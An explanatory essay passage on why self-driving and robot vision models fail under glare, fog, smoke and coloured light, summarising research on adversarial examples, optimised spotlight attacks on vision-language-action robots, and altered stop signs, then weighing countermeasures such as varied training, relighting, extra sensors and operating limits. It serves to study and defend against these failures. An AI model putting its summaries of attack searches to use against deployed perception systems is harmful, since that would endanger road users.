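1. Training rewards a network for predicting labels, so the network learns any cue that predicts them, including cues that people don't use.
2. Some of these cues are fragile. A change that leaves the object obvious to a person can remove the cue or make it point to the wrong label.
3. An attacker looks for such a change, and unusual light can produce one by accident.
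4. So natural failures and deliberate attacks have the same cause.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) provides the evidence for the first two steps. The paper defines a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, which means that f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the most harmful small change to every image. Useful features that fail this test are "non-robust".

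The team tested whether networks learn non-robust features from ordinary photographs, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They changed the pixels of each training picture very slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabeled it as that class. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now have the label "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of normal test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the normal pictures.

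In a second, harsher version, the team gave all the images in each class the label of one other class, so that all the dogs might become cats. A network that learned what people see in those pictures would call real dogs cats and score close to zero, but the new network still got 43.7% right. It must have learned something from the slight pixel changes that also held for normal photographs.

The same experiment may explain why unrelated networks share weaknesses. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures. The designs that learned the most from these pictures were also fooled most often by attacks prepared on another network.

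Two findings limit the argument. Ilyas and colleagues concede that attacks can have other causes, since Preetum Nakkiran had built attacks that don't exploit non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed what label a computer had given to adversarial images. They did well above chance on most images, so people can apparently detect some of these cues. This weakens the claim that the cues are incomprehensible to humans, but it is less of a problem for the argument above, which only needs people not to rely on them.

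The bigger limitation is that the experiment did not test the effects of light or weather. It shows that attackers can exploit fragile cues, but not whether a sunset disrupts the same cues.

### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect attacks to one kind of accidental damage, random noise. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so it can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Somewhere in that space lies the error set, which contains every image that the network gets wrong. Suppose that noise of strength σ pushes a picture into the error set in a share μ of cases. If the boundary of the set is flat, the distance d from the clean picture to the nearest error is

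d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33 and d is 0.23. A typical noisy picture is much further from the clean one, at σ × √3,072, or about 5.54. An attacker can therefore cause an error with a change about 24 times smaller than the noise. Noise spreads over thousands of directions, and hardly any of it points towards the boundary, whereas an attacker puts the whole change into the one direction that matters.

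Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but when Ford and colleagues measured the distances for several of them, most were close to the formula's values. For images that are already noisy, a theorem shows that the median distance is at most the formula's value, whatever the shape of the boundary. The team concluded that researchers studying attacks and those studying corrupted images are working on essentially the same problem.

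This probably doesn't extend to light. Noise changes 3,072 numbers independently, but a simple colour cast changes only three gains. In three dimensions the nearest error is still 0.23 away, while a typical random change is only about 0.17 in size. By this rough analogy, if a network fails on 1% of random colour casts, the nearest harmful cast is stronger than a typical one, and people could see it. That would fit the attacks with shadows and relit photographs, which all make visible changes.

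Ford and colleagues also found evidence against a simple common cause. They tested a CIFAR-10 network that others had trained on attacked images (adversarial training). On pictures with severely reduced contrast it got 55.3% right, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network, and it also did worse in simulated fog. Training an ImageNet classifier on noisy pictures had a similar side effect. It raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% in noise but lowered it from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% at reduced contrast. Glare and fog harm a car's view mainly by reducing contrast, so these losses matter more for driving than the gains in noise.

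### The argument for separate problems

1. If natural failures and attacks had the same cause, networks that resist attacks would also do better on unaltered photographs from new sources.
2. Mostly they don't, and some do worse.
3. So the causes are largely different.

Testing the second step takes some care, because a better network tends to score higher on every test. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one network whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on new photographs and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second still scores higher, but it loses far more. They therefore measure "effective robustness":

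effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − the accuracy expected from the network's score on the standard test

The expected value comes from a line fitted to ordinary networks. The team tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. Their main comparison used ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that repeats the standard ImageNet test. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to synthetic corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. A network's resistance to attacks was therefore practically useless for predicting how well it would handle the new photographs. Training on more data helped most, though not always. In the best case, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

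There were exceptions. On two collections of nearly identical video frames, where the score depends on the worst frame in each group, adversarially trained networks scored an average of 6.7 and 4.9 points higher than expected. A car's cameras also produce nearly identical frames. But adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, so the ResNet-50 versions still scored 8.5 and 0.7 points below the same network without it. On drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, adversarial training raised one network's actual score by 5.7 points. Resistance to attack therefore carries over to some natural changes, but none of these collections isolates a change of light, so they can't show whether it would help at sunset.

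### A possible reason why resistance doesn't carry over

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely more on backgrounds. They distinguish core features, which belong to the object, from spurious features, such as backgrounds, which only accompany it in the training data. If a network uses only core features, an attacker who can change an image by a limited total amount can concentrate the whole change on them. If the network also uses the background, the attacker has to divide the change between the two. Training against such an attacker therefore encourages a network to use the background.

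In the mathematical model, the effect depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. If the limit applies to each feature separately, the attacker can change many features without having to change any of them less, and the network relies on spurious features only when they are larger in scale than the core ones.

The team checked the prediction on twenty adversarially trained networks. In one test, they pasted objects onto backgrounds typical of their class and then onto random ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy on the random backgrounds, while a version with strong adversarial training lost 18.9%. Adversarially trained networks also lost more accuracy than their lower standard accuracy would predict on photographs of household objects in unusual settings. They showed no extra loss on the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C, which leave each object in its usual surroundings.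 That result covers many corruptions together, so it doesn't contradict the losses in fog and low contrast that Ford and colleagues found.

An orange sky changes what surrounds a traffic light more than it changes the lamp. A detector that relies more on the surroundings could therefore do worse under such a sky, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Another experiment by Moayeri and colleagues creates a problem for the one-cause argument. They made most CIFAR-10 pictures in five classes slightly redder and most in the other five slightly greener. People don't use a faint tint to tell a dog from a ship, and relying on cues that people don't use is supposed to make networks vulnerable to attack. But the more reliably the tint predicted the class, the better the networks did under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same tints. Smoke-filtered daylight would redden every picture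 and presumably ruin the cue, so a network that relied on the tint to resist attacks could still fail in smoke.

Recent models show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models, including six adversarially trained versions of CLIP. Those versions scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, the collection of natural photographs that fool classifiers. Ordinary CLIP scored higher, although the two did about equally well on standard ImageNet pictures. The SigLIP2 models did best overall, which Jia and colleagues suspect is due to more varied training data.

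The CLIP model in *The Geometry of Robustness* also got worse on ImageNet-A after further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, without attacks. Much of the decline may therefore come from retraining a broad model on a narrower set of pictures, rather than from the attacks. There seems to be no comparable test of current driving detectors.

The weakest part of the argument that natural failures and attacks are separate problems is the assumption that a shared cause would have a shared fix. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on cues that small pixel changes can break, so it has to use others, such as backgrounds, which can fail when the scene changes. Natural failures and attacks could both come from reliance on cues that people don't use, even if the cues differ. The evidence is good reason not to expect one fix to work for both, but it doesn't rule out a shared cause.

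### The argument from search

Another explanation is that natural conditions and deliberate attacks trigger the same weaknesses at different rates, wherever those weaknesses come from. Suppose a network fails under certain lighting settings. Ordinary daylight produces those settings only when the weather and time of day happen to create them, but an attacker searches for them. The network would therefore fail rarely in daylight and often under attack.

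Let s be a lighting setting and x(s) the picture of the scene under that setting. P describes how often each setting occurs, and S is the set of settings an attacker may use. With the loss L from the previous section,

average error = the mean of L(f(x(s)), y), with s drawn from P

worst-case error = the maximum of L(f(x(s)), y) over all s in S

Ordinary training lowers a model's average error, and ordinary testing measures it. Adversarial training tries to lower the maximum error. Liu and colleagues searched for that maximum by relighting photographs with simulated lamps.

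Suppose that L is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and that 1% of settings cause a failure. The average error is then 0.01 and the worst-case error is 1. Someone who knows nothing about the network and tries 300 independent random settings has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one failure. A search that learns from each result should need fewer tries. But 300 slight variations on one sunset are not independent, so they would count as far fewer than 300 independent tries.

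If engineers reduce the share of harmful settings from 1% to 0.0001%, the average error falls by a factor of 10,000, but the worst-case error stays at 1. This may partly explain why resistance to attack and performance on new photographs had almost no correlation.

The weak point of this argument is that daylight and attackers produce different lighting. An attacker can project a coloured hexagon onto a stop sign, which daylight will practically never do, but can't turn the sky over a whole city orange. An attacker also can't try 300 settings on a passing car, and has to test them beforehand on a copy of the car's network or on one similar enough for the results to carry over. Searching through settings explains well why a chosen shadow is more dangerous than a random one, but it explains much less about the difference between invisible pixel noise and a sunset.

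### Large fleets and shared skies

A large fleet can encounter weaknesses through mileage alone, without an attacker searching for them. If a car meets a particular scene once in ten million miles on average, a company that tests its software for one million miles has a 90% chance of never encountering it, and even after ten million miles the chance is 37%. Cars using Tesla's Full Self-Driving had covered close to 10 billion miles by April 2026, enough to meet such a scene about 1,000 times. Most of those encounters might end harmlessly, particularly with an attentive driver, but at that mileage the scene is common enough to matter.

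An unusual sky can also affect every car in a city at once. Suppose an operator has 1,000 driverless cars, and unusual light makes each one stop in the road on one day in 1,000, for an average of one stopped car a day. If the failures are independent, ten or more cars will stop on the same day about once in nine million days. But if one kind of smoky sky causes all the failures, all 1,000 cars will stop on the same day about once every three years, even though the failure rate per car is the same. A crew that can easily recover one car a day could not clear 1,000 in an afternoon, and some of the stopped cars might block fire engines.

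Real failures would fall between these extremes. Low sun mainly affects the cars that face it, while smoke like San Francisco's in September 2020 can cover every street. Cars in one fleet are likely to fail together because they usually run the same software. Different companies' cars might too, if separately trained networks learn similar fragile cues, as the work of Ilyas and colleagues suggests. No public fleet record seems to show how strongly such failures are correlated.

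### Altered signs in fog and low sun

Natural conditions and deliberate changes can also occur together, but few studies combine them. In February 2026, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one that does, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They used a driving simulator to test whether five detectors could recognize a stop sign as a car approached it at 30 miles per hour. All five had been trained on the same collection of general photographs, with no extra training on driving scenes.

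At that speed, the car needs 25.55 metres to stop on a dry road. The team averaged the five detectors' confidence scores, counting any score below 0.20 as zero, and required an average of at least 0.75 by the time the car was that far from the sign. They chose the threshold for this experiment and don't present it as a general safety standard.

The first set had 972 scenarios, which combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction, from a clear view to a largely hidden sign. Fog and a low sun had the greatest effect among the weather settings. The second set had 1,056 scenarios, with more extreme weather, obstacles such as trees and bushes, and signs with graffiti, printed patches or a changed appearance. The altered sign in the table had a different contrast, texture and colour. The paper doesn't describe this alteration as the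 result of a search for changes that fool these five detectors, so a determined attacker might find one that fools them more often.

| Sign | Weather | Sun's height | Average score at 25.55 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Clear | High | Above 0.75 |
| Unaltered, partly behind a tree | Overcast, heavy rain, 57% fog | 10° | 0.70 |
| Altered | Clear | 75° | 0.40 |
| Altered | Clear, "glare" | −10° | 0.40 |
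| Altered | 71% fog | 10° | 0.02 |

Altering the sign alone brought the score well below the threshold in perfect weather. The run with glare scored no lower at the stopping distance, so low sun did not appear to make the alteration more harmful. But this result is poor evidence about glare, because Vassilev and colleagues set the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, where a real sun couldn't shine into the camera. They describe it as directly ahead of the car, but treat the same setting as night elsewhere in the paper.

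Fog and a low sun together lowered the altered sign's score by 0.38, from 0.40 to 0.02. Vassilev and colleagues describe difficult conditions as compounding, which would mean that the combination does more harm than the separate effects added together. Checking this requires the score of an unaltered sign in the same fog and light, which their case studies don't include. The effects compound if fog and low sun lower an unaltered sign's score by less than 0.38, simply add up if they lower it by exactly 0.38, and overlap if they lower it by more.

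In the run with the tree, the sun was at the same height and the weather was bad in other ways too, but the unaltered sign still scored 0.70. If the score in clear weather was about 0.90, all of those conditions together lowered it by only 0.20, which suggests that the effects compound. But the fog was thinner in that run and the scores were erratic. The average rose above 0.75 when the car was 19.55 metres away and then fell sharply again, so it is unclear whether the effects add up or compound. The answer also depends on how the drop is measured, because a score that is already at 0.40 can't fall by more than 0.40, however thick the fog.

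The study also has some evidence of correlated failure. The team expected disagreement among the five detectors to reveal trouble, but in some runs all five missed the sign and agreed closely on a very low score. This also happened on a real road, where a test car approached a stop sign partly hidden by a person at 25 miles per hour, and all five detectors gave scores near zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres. The person may simply have hidden too much of the sign, and detectors trained on the same photographs are likely to miss the same things. But cars in a single fleet have even more in common than these five detectors, since they usually run the same network.

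## Countermeasures and what each can fix

Colour casts, false detections and missed detections have different causes, so a measure that fixes one can leave the others untouched or make them worse. Developers can change what the network learns, correct the image before it reaches the network, add sensors that don't depend on daylight, or limit when the car drives.

### Training on varied light

Training a network on streets under many colours of light should make an orange sky less of a problem. But the network may learn not to use colour at all, as happened in a July 2026 experiment with robot arms.

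*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) tests vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Its program, FLARE, searches for harmful spotlights by varying six settings: the hue, saturation and brightness of the light's colour, and the light's intensity, height and beam width. A spotlight scores higher the further it diverts the robot arm from its usual path, and higher still if the arm fails the task. FLARE tries 300 spotlights. It picks the first 50 at random and uses earlier scores to choose the rest.

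The team trained a small model, SmolVLA, once on ordinary images and once on images with heavy random changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The table gives the percentage of simulated tasks that each version completed.

| Task suite | Training | Ordinary light | Random spotlights | Optimised spotlight | Greyscale images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Ordinary | 81.2 | 15.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
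| LIBERO-Spatial | Varied | 79.4 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 80.1 |
| LIBERO-Object | Ordinary | 89.4 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| LIBERO-Object | Varied | 89.8 | 91.6 | 93.2 | 90.5 |
| LIBERO-10 | Ordinary | 58.4 | 22.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LIBERO-10 | Varied | 50.2 | 49.2 | 47.2 | 47.8 |

Random spotlights caused most of the damage, so the weakness doesn't depend on an attacker. Varied training seems to fix it, but does so by making the model stop using colour. The retrained model did as well on greyscale images as on colour ones. Its training had rotated hues by up to 180 degrees, enough to turn any hue into any other, while the correct movement stayed the same, so colour no longer helped predict the movement.

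The team then moved to a real arm, with the cameras' automatic exposure and white balance switched on. In one task colour didn't matter. In the other, the arm had to pick up either a red or a blue ball, as instructed. The team also tried a third kind of training, ChromaGuard, which varies everything except hue. These are SmolVLA's success rates, in per cent:

| Training | Colour irrelevant, ordinary light | Colour irrelevant, spotlight | Colour needed, ordinary light | Colour needed, spotlight |
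|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.5 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 21.3 |
| Varied, including hue | 77.5 | 67.5 | 48.8 | 37.5 |
| Varied, hue fixed | 85.0 | 67.5 | 95.0 | 88.8 |

The 48.8% success rate is 39 successes in 80 trials. Grasping the wrong colour caused about 37 of the 41 failures, so the arm was choosing between the balls roughly at random. ChromaGuard also did best when the balls were red and pink (82.5% in ordinary light, 72.5% under the spotlight).

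The result was weaker for a second model, π0.5, which completed the colour task in 47.5% of trials after ordinary training and 51.3% with ChromaGuard. Every failure with ChromaGuard was a colour error. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that π0.5's original training had left it poor at telling colours apart. If so, keeping hue fixed can only preserve a model's existing ability to distinguish colours.

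A car has to tell red from amber, which are closer in hue than red and blue. In the earlier illustrative values, a red lamp has a hue of 3 degrees and an amber one 29. Even the robot software's default variation of 18 degrees either way would spread red up to 21 degrees and amber down to 11, so the two would overlap. A network trained this way could still use the position of the lit lamp, except at a single flashing beacon, where red means stop and yellow means proceed with caution.

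This is an inference, because nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a driving network. Developers of such networks train on far more images and would probably notice a model that confused signals in ordinary light. The balls also reflected the spotlight, whereas a signal emits its own light. Keeping hue fixed doesn't prepare a network for white-balance errors, which shift hue. Based on the image-formation equation, a variation better suited to roads would change the simulated light on every surface, leave the lamps unchanged, and then apply the camera's white balance to the whole frame.

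### Removing the light from the image

Another approach to colour casts is to calculate an image that barely changes with the illuminant. A common version combines the raw red, green and blue values (R, G and B) of each pixel into one number:

F = ln G − α × ln B − (1 − α) × ln R

Brightness cancels out, because doubling all three values adds and subtracts the same amount. Colour temperature cancels too, if the light has the spectrum of a glowing body and each channel responds to a narrow band of wavelengths. A change of temperature then adds an amount proportional to 1/λ to each logarithm, where λ is the channel's wavelength. The right α makes these amounts cancel:

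α / λ(blue) + (1 − α) / λ(red) = 1 / λ(green)

For channels at 450, 540 and 610 nanometres, α is about 0.36. A white lane line has an F of 0 at noon and −0.08 under the sunset light of (1, 0.6, 0.3) used earlier, so most of the colour cast disappears. Shadow edges also fade, because shade differs from sunlight mainly in brightness and colour temperature.

But the yellow line from the first section also has an F of −0.08 at noon. Its paint differs from white in almost the same way as sunset light differs from noon light, so removing the effect of sunset also removes the difference between yellow and white. A car that used only this image would struggle to tell which lines separate opposing traffic, so it would need the ordinary colour image as well.

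The moon is a more promising case. The illustrative low moon and amber lamp differ by only 3 degrees in hue, but their F values are −0.08 and 0.72, because only the moon's light is reddened sunlight. The gap may be smaller in practice, since real camera filters overlap and the lamp's blue value is faint. Nobody seems to have tested this on phantom traffic lights.

The method works better in daylight than at night, when street lamps with very different spectra light the road. It also can't undo glare, because glare adds light to every channel instead of scaling the channel's values.

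### Relighting by a generative model

A generative model can redraw a dark or foggy picture as if the light were good, which is meant to fix missed detections. In *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor*, published in November, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) adapted an image generator with 4 billion parameters to replace the light in a picture with neutral, uniform light, then passed the result to an object detector.

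On ExDark, a collection of real low-light photographs, a detector trained and tested on relit pictures reached a mean average precision of 0.871, against 0.766 for the best earlier method. The team also tried computer-generated street scenes, using a detector trained only on clear daylight:

| Condition | Without relighting | With relighting |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.544 | 0.807 |
| Rain | 0.816 | 0.812 |
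| Overcast | 0.907 | 0.812 |
| Sunset | 0.905 | 0.810 |

Relighting brought the detector's score to about 0.81 in every condition, a large gain in fog but a loss at sunset, where the detector had been doing well. The generator probably introduces flaws that cap the score. Xu and colleagues found that it sometimes invents details, such as altered lettering. A plausible invented detail is worse than a blur if it covers a pedestrian or changes a signal. Instructing the generator to remove all existing lighting also seems risky for images of traffic lights, because the signal is itself a light. The street test results don't include signal colours.

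The team therefore proposes to relight only when the detector's highest confidence score falls below 0.3. This rule can fail in glare, because one clearly visible car nearby can keep the highest score above 0.3 while the sun hides a person further away.

In a driving simulator with traffic cones on a racetrack, relighting cut the share of cones the car hit at sunset from 32.75% to 21.44%, about the daytime rate. For continuous relighting at sunset, this test found 19.4 collisions a lap, but a separate comparison in the same paper found 30.4, and there is no obvious explanation for the difference. The team tested the confidence rule only by replaying recorded scores, so the paper doesn't show that the rule would prevent collisions in a moving car.

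### Simulating rare skies

Simulation can supply the examples that road recordings lack, and it can help with all three failures if the images are realistic. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a model that generates driving scenes as camera images and lidar data. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos, so it can produce scenes that no Waymo car has recorded, including a tornado and a drive out of a fire. Engineers can change a scene's weather or time of day with a written instruction. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded, which the company considers its most realistic method.

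Waymo calls the scenes hyper-realistic in its announcement but gives no measurement of realism. A generated sunset can look right to a person even if its sun saturates too few pixels or spreads too little veiling glare, and a detector could then pass a test with that scene but fail on a real road. Web videos also come from many cameras, whose lenses and processing differ from those on the car.

The best check is to recreate a real drive and compare the detector's errors on the recording with its errors on the copy, object by object. Engineers could do this with matched day and night pictures such as DarkDriving's, by generating a night version of each day picture and comparing it with the real night picture. Physics also provides simpler checks. White and grey surfaces under the same light should shift by the same ratios, and the lidar data should hardly change when only the time of day does.

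Engineers can also check whether simulated failures happen on a real car. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) simulated sensor faults in Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and reproduced more than 60% of the resulting safety violations on a physical car. This agreement is useful, but the study tested faults such as a cracked lens or raindrops, not unusual skies. Checking simulated failures on a real car also can't reveal failures that the simulator never produces.

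### What other sensors keep, and what they can't read

Radar, lidar and thermal cameras mainly address missed detections. Radar measures the echoes of radio waves, and a thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm objects give off. Zhang and colleagues rated how badly various conditions affect each sensor, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (severe):

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Thermal camera |
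|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong light | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Dense smoke or mist (visibility under 100 m) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Fog (visibility under 500 m) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Haze or smog (visibility over 2 km) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ratings are from 2021 and simplify many different experiments, but they show that lidar is a good backup in glare and a poor one in dense smoke. In one fog-chamber test with a visibility of 17 metres, lidar detected a person only 13 metres ahead, and with very few points. Radar copes best throughout, but its low resolution makes it hard to recognise a pedestrian or the shape of an object.

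The table doesn't cover road dust. In August 2025, a Waymo taxi drove through a dust storm in Phoenix under a dark orange sky and steered around a fallen tree, according to Phoenix New Times' *Waymo records apocalyptic drive through epic Phoenix haboob* (2025). Arizona's transport department advises drivers to pull over in such storms. A time-lapse video of the drive suggests the car coped, but it can't show whether the sensors missed anything.

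None of these sensors can detect the colour of a traffic light. Lidar measures how strongly an object reflects its laser, and radar does not detect the lamp's light. In May 2026, a Dallas Waymo taxi equipped with lidar and radar ran a red light that the company described as "heavily dimmed" from the right-turn lane, according to FOX 4's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in Dallas*.

Lidar could still show that a traffic light is false, because a real housing 33 metres ahead reflects laser pulses and the moon returns none. Unlike a signal map, this check works for new traffic lights, though a distant housing may return too few points to confirm that it is there.

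Extra sensors can fail too. All the violations that Tian and colleagues found occurred in a system that combines cameras with lidar. Zhang and colleagues also cite tests in which dust on a lidar's surface cut its maximum range by 75%.

### The camera-only dispute

Tesla argues that a driverless car has to solve vision anyway. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* reports that Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, argued at a 2019 company event that the information is in the images because people designed signs, signals and road markings for eyes. On this view, lidar is a crutch that gives early progress but lets developers put off the real problem. Ashok Elluswamy made the same argument in January 2026, saying that cameras already capture enough information and that extracting it is "an AI problem", according to New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy's 'need AI, not sensors' claim*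 (2026).

Tesla dropped radar in 2021 because, according to Elon Musk, cameras deliver several orders of magnitude more data per second than radar (Engadget's *Tesla starts phasing out radar sensors in favor of vision-only Autopilot*). He also said that vision had become so good that radar was adding more noise than signal (Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reproduces the post). This is a reasonable complaint about low-resolution radar, such as the unit that probably couldn't distinguish the Williston trailer from a road sign.

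The other argument is cost. Miller estimates that in 2019 Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to a car, while a Waymo might have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers. Cheaper cars gave Tesla a larger fleet and more training data. It recorded over a billion miles, compared with Waymo's 10 million.

Testing partly answered early fears about Teslas without radar. In May 2021, Consumer Reports withdrew its top recommendation from the affected cars, and the IIHS planned to do the same (Krisher, 2021). *After Model 3, Y Tesla Removes Radar From Model S, X* (Nedelea, 2022) reports that the IIHS accepted the cars after testing them. Neither report mentions a test in low sun.

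Critics reply that AI can't extract information the image doesn't contain. Glare or dust can blind several cameras at once, so eight cameras provide less redundancy than one camera and one radar. In January 2026, John Krafcik, Waymo's former chief executive, said that Tesla's system has a "bad case of myopia" and that human vision is far more capable than a car's cameras (Electrek, 2026). CarAdvice's *Elon Musk overruled Tesla engineers on removing high-tech radars*, citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that some Tesla engineers had warned that cars without radar could make basic errors in bright sunlight. Miller adds that human drivers are a low standard and that the cost argument is weakening. A lidar that cost $75,000 in 2007 had equivalents for around $500 by 2020.

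Futurism quotes an August 2025 post in which Musk asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He concluded that this ambiguity increases risk.

If the sensors' errors are independent, the car can combine their reports by multiplying the odds that an obstacle is ahead by a likelihood ratio for each report. This ratio is the probability of the report when there is an obstacle divided by its probability when there isn't. Suppose the odds of a stopped car ahead are 1 to 1,000, and the radar reports one. If the radar detects 90% of stopped cars and gives a false echo 1% of the time when there is none, its ratio is 90, and the odds rise to 90 to 1,000, or about 1 to 11.

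- In clear light, the cameras miss a stopped car once in 1,000 times, so their silence has a ratio of about 0.001. The combined probability of a stopped car is under 0.01%, and the car should drive on.
- In strong glare, the cameras miss nine stopped cars in ten, so their silence has a ratio of 0.9. The combined probability is about 7.5%, well above the 1% threshold for braking in the earlier example.

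So neither sensor should always override the other. But Musk's objection is reasonable when the radar is bad. If false echoes occurred half the time, the radar's ratio would fall to 1.8 and its report would hardly matter even in glare. The software also has to measure how degraded the camera images are at that moment, so combining sensors depends on the same degradation detection that NHTSA alleges is deficient in Tesla's cars.

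The critics seem to have the better argument about missed detections in glare and dust, at least with modern radar. Extra sensors help much less with misread signals, and Tesla is right that better vision is the main remedy there. Comparing Waymo's and Tesla's crash records can't isolate the effect of the sensors, because the companies also differ in software, maps and operating areas. A better test would be to drive the same cars in low sun with radar switched on and off. Tesla's current use of radar is also unclear. Miller writes that the company brought back a high-resolution radar in late 2023, while Jalopnik describes its newer cars as having none.

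### Slowing, stopping and staying off the road

When a car can't detect its surroundings well enough, it can slow down, pull over or stay parked. This can make all three failures less dangerous, though it doesn't correct any image. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the company allows it to drive. Waymo (2019) accepts that some conditions are unfit for any driver, human or automated.

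Operating limits can be simple. Zhang and colleagues describe a driverless shuttle at the University of Michigan that stopped running whenever its wipers had to work continuously. General Motors prohibits using Super Cruise, its Level 2 system, in fog, rain and snow, but this rule works only if drivers follow it.

A driverless taxi has to assess the conditions without a driver's help. Waymo (2022) describes classifying the weather with the car's own sensors, for example from raindrops on the sensor windows, and comparing the results with those from dedicated visibility sensors. *How Waymo's self-driving cars handle fog in SF* (Wessling, 2021) reports that the company's cars also leave a longer gap to the vehicle ahead in fog.

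Slowing down helps in poor visibility because the car needs less distance to stop. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 90 metres to stop from 67 miles per hour but only 16 from 25. In the fog-chamber test, where lidar detected a person at 13 metres, a car would have had to stay below about 22 miles per hour to stop in time. A self-driving service could therefore keep operating on city streets in haze that makes a freeway unsafe.

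Stopping also creates problems. At about 6 a.m. on 11 April 2023, several Waymo cars in San Francisco pulled over in dense fog and held up some traffic until the fog began to clear, according to Reuters' *Waymo vehicles pull over in California due to fog* (2023). The cars' software had determined that they couldn't continue safely, but a stopped car in fog is an obstacle for drivers who can't see it.

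An operator can avoid driving in bad conditions by withdrawing its whole fleet beforehand, if the forecast is accurate. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November 2026, ahead of heavy rain and flooding, after several taxis had stalled in the previous week's rain. Waymo was responding to water on the road rather than poor visibility, but the same procedure would work for smoke.

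Forecasts sometimes come too late. *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that roads in Atlanta flooded in May 2026 before the official alerts that the service relied on were issued. A month earlier, an empty Waymo detected a possibly impassable flood on a 40-mph road and slowed down, but drove into it anyway. Waymo narrowed its operating limits the same day and later recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. The car noticed the hazard, so better sensors alone wouldn't have prevented the error. Similarly, a car that detects glare but keeps most of its speed is only slightly safer than one that doesn't detect it.

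No driverless service seems to have publicly paused for low sun or published a rule about it. Such a rule would be easier to plan than one for fog, because the sun's position is known years ahead. In San Francisco around the equinox, the sun takes about 50 minutes to sink the last 10 degrees to the horizon. During that time, an operator could keep its cars off westbound freeways, or slow them there, without closing the rest of the service. The main drawback is that for part of the year those 50 minutes fall in the evening rush hour.
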